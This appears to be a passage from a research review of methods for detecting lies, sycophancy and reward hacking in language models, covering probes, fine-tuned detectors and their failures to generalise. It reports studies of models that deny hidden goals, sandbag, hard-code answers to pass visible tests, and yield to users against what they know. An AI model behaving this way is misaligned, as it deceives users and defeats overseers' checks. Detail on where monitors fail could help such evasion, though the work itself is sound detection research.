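Training a whole language model as the detector did not solve the transfer problem in an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They asked each model a question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for second answers that contradicted the first. The settings included denying an ability, defending a company and giving a false account of one's own reasoning.

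They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training. The AUROC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on the other half it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Much larger models often did better with a prompt alone, and Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99.

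Training a detector on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII art helped it detect a model that underperformed at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lie did. The chess result is ambiguous, though, because the two settings share both similar wording and a false claim of inability.

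Some of the responses labelled as lies may not have been lies. In one setting, a star next to an answer option led the model to choose it, and the model then justified the choice without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice, so its explanation may have been mistaken rather than dishonest. A model playing a spokesperson may also hold different beliefs while in the role. About a quarter of the labels changed when an AI judge reviewed them. A detector trained on such labels might learn the format of each setting because the examples labelled as lies have no deeper property in common.

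### Choosing which directions a probe may use

A probe may fail on a new kind of lie even when the activations contain the information needed to detect it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to limit probes to the parts of the activations most likely to transfer. They trained on role-play lies in Llama 3.1 8B and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model described each of the first 100 directions, based on the training examples that scored highest and lowest along it, and rated how well that direction would generalize. The final probe used only the 19 top-rated directions.

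| Test data | Probe on all activations | Probe on the 19 selected directions | Directions chosen using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper limit, because a developer would not have labels for an unseen kind of lie. The selected directions recover 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. A probe limited to the original probe's most heavily weighted directions did no better than the original, which suggests that the features most useful on the training data were often specific to role-play. All these results come from one model and one training set.

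### The same words, honest or false

Sometimes a lie can't be identified from its wording. When a model writes "I do not know the answer", it is lying only if it knows the answer. Al Zami and colleagues tested two directions on such denials in replies to questions about hazardous subjects.

The persona direction is the model's average activation when playing deceptive characters minus its average when playing honest ones. The knowledge direction comes from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial of knowledge. It is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. Because the denial never varies, its wording can't contribute to the direction.

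As a control, they scored the same denials along 1,000 random directions. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of these exceeded.

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

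Random directions can score above 0.7 here, probably because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence on its own. The knowledge direction scores above the random range on three models, but only narrowly on Qwen, and the Gemma test has just 34 lies. On Llama, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.779 at the same layer, about as well as the knowledge direction.

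The persona directions mostly tracked the wording of the replies. One, built from characters who deny or admit knowledge, flagged 88% of the lies in Llama's full set of replies to these questions. It also flagged 95% of the honest denials but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Adding the persona and knowledge directions together did not make a dependable detector. It caught 38% of Llama's lies on average, at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers in each dataset.

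In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with broader training data. Their 163,016 transcripts come from 28 families of examples, with equal numbers of true and false final statements and controls for length. In most families, the final statement answers a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The original reply and the follow-up answer can each be honest or false, but the label depends only on the follow-up answer. A suspicious conversation can end in an honest admission, so the probe can't rely on suspicious content alone.

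In nearly all the training examples, the transcript shows whether the last statement is false, but the tests included lies that a transcript can't reveal. In one test, two fine-tuned versions of a Qwen model both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Text alone can't explain this result, but the probe might be detecting traces of fine-tuning that show which version produced the activations.

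Other tests reduce that concern. Within each of eight fine-tuned versions, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared denials of its real goal with denials of goals it did not have. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five versions and 0.63 for the worst. One version steered enterprise customers toward a fictional company but behaved normally with free users. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The weights and the goal were the same in both cases, so neither a fixed trace of fine-tuning nor the topic can easily explain the difference.

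Hollinsworth and colleagues used only clear cases in these tests, keeping lies and honest denials only when a second monitor agreed with the label. A simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model itself assigned to admitting and denying the falsehood, did about as well as the probes. Its median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe, a small transformer that reads activations from several layers and tokens.

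### One deception direction or several?

Poor transfer alone doesn't show that a model represents each kind of lie separately, because the probe may have learned to detect a particular prompt or style instead. Von Klinski and colleagues greatly improved transfer by changing only a linear probe's training data and token position. A probe that succeeds on every kind of lie it was trained on may be adding up separate features rather than detecting a shared one.

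The failure to transfer between domains is stronger evidence for separate representations of deception than the results from probes restricted to a few dimensions. Kumar rejects a single deception direction partly because a probe restricted to one dimension scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more recovered the signal. This shows that the signal is spread over several dimensions, but a single direction can still combine them. An ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the clean data.

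There is also direct evidence of features that only some kinds of lie share. After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues found other directions that detected one kind of falsehood and were near chance on the rest. The scores of Natarajan and colleagues' 16 type-specific probes fell into four clusters, so the probes were less distinct than their names suggest. Most of these findings would be explained if models have both shared and specific features, as Ying and colleagues argue.

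The model may not use the general direction. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction reduced it. However, the test used factual questions, which favour directions learned from facts.

For a developer, the number of directions matters less than whether the training data lead a probe to features that a new kind of lie will share. Varied training data helped in the studies by Kumar and by Hollinsworth and colleagues, but combining datasets did not help the fine-tuned detectors of Hopkins and colleagues. The studies differ in the type of detector, the amount of data and the reliability of the labels, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

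### From lying to reward hacking

The deception studies' lessons about experimental design apply to reward hacking more readily than their scores do. Researchers also produce many reward hacks by instructing a model to hack, so a detector could confuse hacking with obedience, or with a prompt about hacking. To adapt style-varied training, researchers could write each exploit with several kinds of comments and variable names, and write honest programs in the same styles. To adapt the obedience test, they could pair some prompts that ask for a shortcut with honest solutions, and some that forbid shortcuts with hacks.

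A reward hack need not involve a lie. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disputes the assumption that deception and lying coincide, and reward hacking overlaps with lying even less. Most of the hard-coded solutions that Jiang and colleagues collected openly name the shortcut in a comment, so a perfect lie detector could fail to flag them. It could also flag a false statement in a program that solves the task properly.

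A follow-up question can turn an action into a possible lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked agents questions such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They inserted the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn and used the difference between the probe's scores:

contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

If a word such as "hardcoded" earlier in the transcript raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out. The method reached AUROCs of up to 0.987 on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. One could apply it to reward hacking by asking whether the program solves the task for inputs beyond the visible tests.

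A model's statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. An agent instructed to do a hidden side task has those instructions in its context, but a model that hard-codes answers may think that passing the visible tests is all the user wanted. It could then sincerely deny doing anything wrong, so even a probe that detects every lie would miss the hack.

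## What do sycophancy studies show about detecting agreement?

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's claim despite having learned that the claim is false. Researchers also use the word for flattery and for validating a user's feelings, but agreement is easier to study because they can check whether the claim is true.

Sycophancy counts as reward hacking when approval is the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The developer wants correct and useful answers, but the score reflects only what people like. If they like being agreed with, a model can raise its score by agreeing with their mistakes. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) link sycophancy to this kind of training, which can lead a model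 to change its answer because a user disagrees.

Most of the studies below use only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody pushes it toward a wrong answer, because a model that agrees out of ignorance is not reward hacking.

### The same words for a true and a false claim

If a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and the model replies "Yes, that's right," the reply is sycophantic. The same reply would be correct if the user had written 6. A detector therefore can't identify sycophancy from the reply's words alone. It has to check which claim the reply agrees with and whether that claim is true.

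Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies by whether the model agrees and whether its answer is correct. The four resulting cases show how three simpler detectors could pass for a sycophancy detector:

| Model's reply | Sycophancy detector | Agreement detector | False-claim detector | False-answer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees that the answer is 5 | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
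| Agrees that the answer is 6 | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Rejects the user's 5 | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| Rejects the user's 6 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

A detector that only recognizes agreement will appear to detect sycophancy perfectly if the user is wrong in every test example. So will a detector that only recognizes false claims, if the model agrees with the user in every example. Ruling out all three alternatives requires examples where the model agrees and disagrees with users who are right, and examples where it does both with users who are wrong. Few datasets contain all four cases.

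### A direction for agreement in general

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user said in some conversations that the Earth is flat and in others that it is round. The prompt asked the model to respond as a friend in a casual conversation and to begin with YES or NO. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Buchan classified these topics as sycophantic, which is a broader use of the word, since questions like cats versus dogs have no correct answer.

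Testing both sides also prevents the opposite mistake of confusing a preference with sycophancy. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it usually rejected the reverse claim, so it apparently did prefer books.

Buchan then subtracted the average layer 8 activation before agreeing replies from the average before disagreeing ones. Adding this vector to the model's activations at double strength cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%, or 20% in a breakdown by category. Agreement started above 90% in both groups, so different starting rates do not explain the gap.

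A test that used only false statements would have missed the side effect. Even before steering, the model agreed with the false side of established facts less than 6% of the time, so steering could lower that rate only slightly.

The vector is meant for steering, but a detector built the same way would have the same flaw. The vector is calculated from examples of agreement and disagreement, without separating agreement with true statements from agreement with false ones. Activations at layer 8 predicted the model's answer on unfamiliar topics with an AUROC of 0.81, but that score measures how well they predicted agreement, regardless of whether the statement was true. A monitor trained on those labels would also flag correct agreement, such as confirming that the Earth is round.

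The model may still represent the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan compared the main directions of variation in each group's activations and found a similarity of 0.15, where 1 means identical. Random splits of the same data had a similarity of 0.32. However, the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste, while the others were facts about subjects such as vaccines and the moon landing. Random splits mix these topics, so subject matter could explain part of the difference.

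### Matched pairs with identical replies

Wu and Wei built a dataset in which neither the topic nor the reply reveals whether the assistant is being sycophantic. They started with 71,708 facts from Wikidata, each stated once correctly and once with a false value taken from another subject. A user presents each version in ten formats, including a hedged guess, a claim of authority and an emotional appeal. The assistant always agrees, and its replies within each pair are identical, so the two versions differ only in whether the user's claim is true.

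In one format, the user says "I don't think the answer is" followed by a value, and the assistant replies "You're right, it isn't." Here, agreement is sycophantic when the value is correct, so a probe can't succeed in every format just by checking whether the value fits the question.

The main probe computes a linear score at every token from the activations of all layers, smooths the scores, and takes the highest. Wu and Wei trained it on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes with up to a million labels, and tested it on kinds of fact absent from training. With the most labels, its error followed

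1 − AUROC ≈ 0.115 × N^(−0.411)

where N is the number of the model's parameters in billions. The formula gives an AUROC of about 0.85 for the smallest model and 0.98 for the largest. The table shows how many labels the probe needed to reach three levels of AUROC.

| Model size | AUROC 0.80 | AUROC 0.90 | AUROC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5,200 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1.5 billion | 1,700 | 130,000 | Not reached |
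| 7 billion | 870 | 3,000 | Not reached |
| 14 billion | 710 | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| 72 billion | 280 | 780 | 2,200 |

On 14 public safety datasets, the same kind of probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had a median AUROC of 0.90 after 32 labels, while here it needed about 3,000. The tasks differ, but the gap suggests that detection is much easier when the classes also differ in wording.

These results rule out an agreement detector, since the assistant agrees in every example, but a detector of false claims would score just as well. Such a detector would raise a false alarm whenever a model corrected a user's mistake. Adding replies that reject the user's claim would test whether the detector makes this error.

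The models were also base models, which are not trained as assistants, and they processed scripted conversations instead of writing the replies themselves. A probe that works on these texts may not detect anything that happens when a model gives in to a user.

A model could easily judge some claims without knowing the fact. In one pair, an Indian politician belongs either to a party from Tamil Nadu or to the National Socialist German Workers' Party. A model could reject the second claim because the name doesn't fit the party. The matched design removes differences in the reply, but a plausible claim and an implausible one still differ in ways other than truth.

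### Where genuine and sycophantic agreement separate

Vennemeyer and colleagues varied whether the user's claim was true in arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. To detect each behaviour, they used the direction from the average activation of examples without it to the average of examples with it.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. In those layers, they separated agreement from disagreement but not sycophantic from genuine agreement. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the detectors separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The same geometry appeared in four other models.

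A detector that reads only early layers may therefore fail to distinguish the two kinds of agreement even when a later layer separates them. But the choice of layer probably does not explain Buchan's result, because the side effect also appeared at layer 16, and that direction pooled both kinds of agreement from the start.

A detector could separate sycophantic from genuine agreement with a high AUROC just by detecting false answers, because the model's answer is false in the first case and true in the second. Steering gives some evidence against this. Adding the sycophancy direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest change in any other behaviour averaged 1.0 point. A direction that only favoured false answers should also have lowered genuine agreement, by making the model reject true claims.

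The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to the directions for both kinds of agreement. A detector trained on agreement could therefore miss a model that flatters the user while giving the right answer.

### Sentences that commit a model to agreeing

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the point at which a model gives in to the user. The study tested four small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on science questions placed at the end of conversations designed to create social pressure. In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village, then suggests a wrong answer involving tidal waves. The model initially favours the correct answer, but switches to the wrong one in a sentence that mentions the village.

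To measure the effect of a sentence, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct from before the sentence − share correct from after it

A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is at least a chosen threshold, and a correct reasoning anchor if its importance is at least that far below zero. The label depends on how the sentence affects the answer, not on how sycophantic it sounds.

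Duszenko compared probes with a TF-IDF word counter and a rule that checked for the word "user". The table gives balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) at an importance threshold of 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Word counter | Keyword rule | Probe minus word counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 56.0% | +15.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | 50.4% | −0.4 points |
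| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 53.3% | +2.9 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | 50.3% | −8.7 points |

Duszenko concludes from the keyword rule's near-chance scores that vocabulary alone is not a confound. But the rule checks for only one word, and the word counter was right about three-quarters of the time on every model. A word that is much more common in sycophantic anchors can still make a poor rule if it is rare. "User" was ten times as common in sycophantic anchors as in correct ones. If it appeared in 13% of sycophantic anchors and 1.3% of correct ones, the rule's balanced accuracy would be (13% + 98.7%) / 2, or about 56%.

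The 15.2-point lead on the Llama model is better evidence that a probe can detect more than the words of a sentence. But the signal may still be in the earlier text, because an activation at the end of a sentence also reflects the conversation and reasoning before it, which a word counter limited to that sentence can't use. If sentences from one conversation appear in both the training and test data, the probe could also score higher just by recognizing the conversation.

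The result on Falcon is also uncertain. Falcon combines a transformer with Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a separate running state, and Duszenko suggests that the sycophancy signal is in that state, where the probe can't detect it. It is also possible that the probes failed to train properly. Duszenko reports that probes at three of Falcon's layers scored exactly 50%, the score of a classifier that gives every example the same label. Yet in the main analysis, a probe at one of those layers, layer 34, separated sycophantic from correct anchors with 79.3% accuracy.

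None of these comparisons can separate sycophancy from agreement, because the user's suggestion is always wrong. A probe that detected only the model's shift toward the user's answer would score just as well as one that detected sycophancy. Testing on conversations in which the user suggests the right answer would distinguish the two probes.

### Attention heads and the user's doubt

Genadi and colleagues studied a form of sycophancy in which the user challenges the model's answer without proposing another. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" An answer counted as sycophantic if the model changed it from correct to incorrect.

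They trained probes on the activations of whole layers and of individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Gemma, a probe on one layer's activations was 99.6% accurate. Only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had a strong signal.

Wording may explain some of this accuracy, since a probe could learn to detect apologies. In the study's example, the sycophantic reply begins "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", while the honest one begins "I understand your doubt, but actually".

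Models also apologize when they honestly correct a mistake. When challenged, Gemma changed a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21% of all questions, and an incorrect answer to a correct one on 11%. A detector that flags both kinds of change is detecting whether the model yielded to the challenge, regardless of whether the new answer was correct. Steering produced another useful test case, in which Gemma apologized for its answer but still gave the correct one.

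The transfer results concern steering, not detection. Genadi and colleagues shifted the selected heads away from the sycophancy direction learned on TruthfulQA, then tested the models on exam questions from two other datasets, MMLU and ARC. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

| Model and questions | No intervention | Random direction in the heads | Instruction to be truthful | Probe direction in the heads |
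|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TruthfulQA | 40.7% | 45.1% | 40.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma, MMLU | 52.0% | 53.8% | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| Gemma, ARC | 52.4% | 52.6% | 53.8% | 51.5% |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 51.7% | 42.7% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.9% | 61.9% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama, ARC | 53.4% | 51.8% | 49.6% | 46.7% |

The probe direction reduced sycophancy in every row, so it has some effect on questions beyond those used to find it. But the effect on new questions was modest. It was less than one point for Gemma on ARC, and a simple instruction worked just as well for Llama on MMLU. All three sets used the same kind of challenge, so the experiment varied the subject of the questions but not the form of the pressure.

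The form of the pressure may matter more, since the most accurate heads paid particular attention to the user's expression of doubt and to the model's own apology. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that different heads respond to different kinds of pressure. They replaced a head's output with its output on the same question without the user's opinion, then checked whether the correct answer returned. When the user named a wrong answer, mostly the same early heads mattered in multiple-choice and free-form questions, with eight of the top ten in common. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads mattered. A detector that reads the heads for one kind of pressure could therefore miss the other.

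The heads that carried a stated opinion would also make a poor sycophancy detector on their own. Chen and colleagues could read the user's suggested answer from these heads much better than the correct answer. The heads presumably also carry the user's suggestion when it is correct, in which case they show what the user believes rather than whether the model is wrong to agree.

Genadi and colleagues used a direction from earlier work to steer Gemma toward truthful answers. This improved its accuracy but hardly reduced how often it reversed its answers. The result fits with the finding that probes trained on other kinds of lies failed to detect sycophantic ones.

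### Honest work that shares the hack's vocabulary

The same code can also be a hack in one programming task and a legitimate solution in another. The hard-coded table for the second-largest-number task is a hack because the program must handle any list, but it would be legitimate if the task limited the input to the two visible lists. Researchers could therefore build pairs with identical code in which only the task differs, like Wu and Wei's pairs with identical replies.

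Those pairs alone would leave the gap that theirs leave. If every solution were a table, a detector could ignore the code and read only the task. General programs have to appear under both tasks too:

| Task | Program | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Any list | Table of two answers | Hack |
| Any list | General algorithm | Honest |
| Only the two lists | Table of two answers | Honest |
| Only the two lists | General algorithm | Honest |

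A word counter could still get all four right by giving one point for "any list" and one for a table, and flagging only cases that score two. To prevent this, researchers would need to state the allowed inputs in many ways and test the detector on phrasings that were not in its training data.

Other honest work shares a hack's vocabulary without any change to the task. An agent might edit a test file because the user asked it to fix a wrong expected value, or discuss hard-coding the answers and decide against it. These examples belong in their own group in the results, because a detector could flag nearly all of them without much effect on its overall false positive rate if they were mixed into a large set of ordinary honest work. If 2% of honest examples were of this kind, flagging every one would raise that rate by at most two percentage points.
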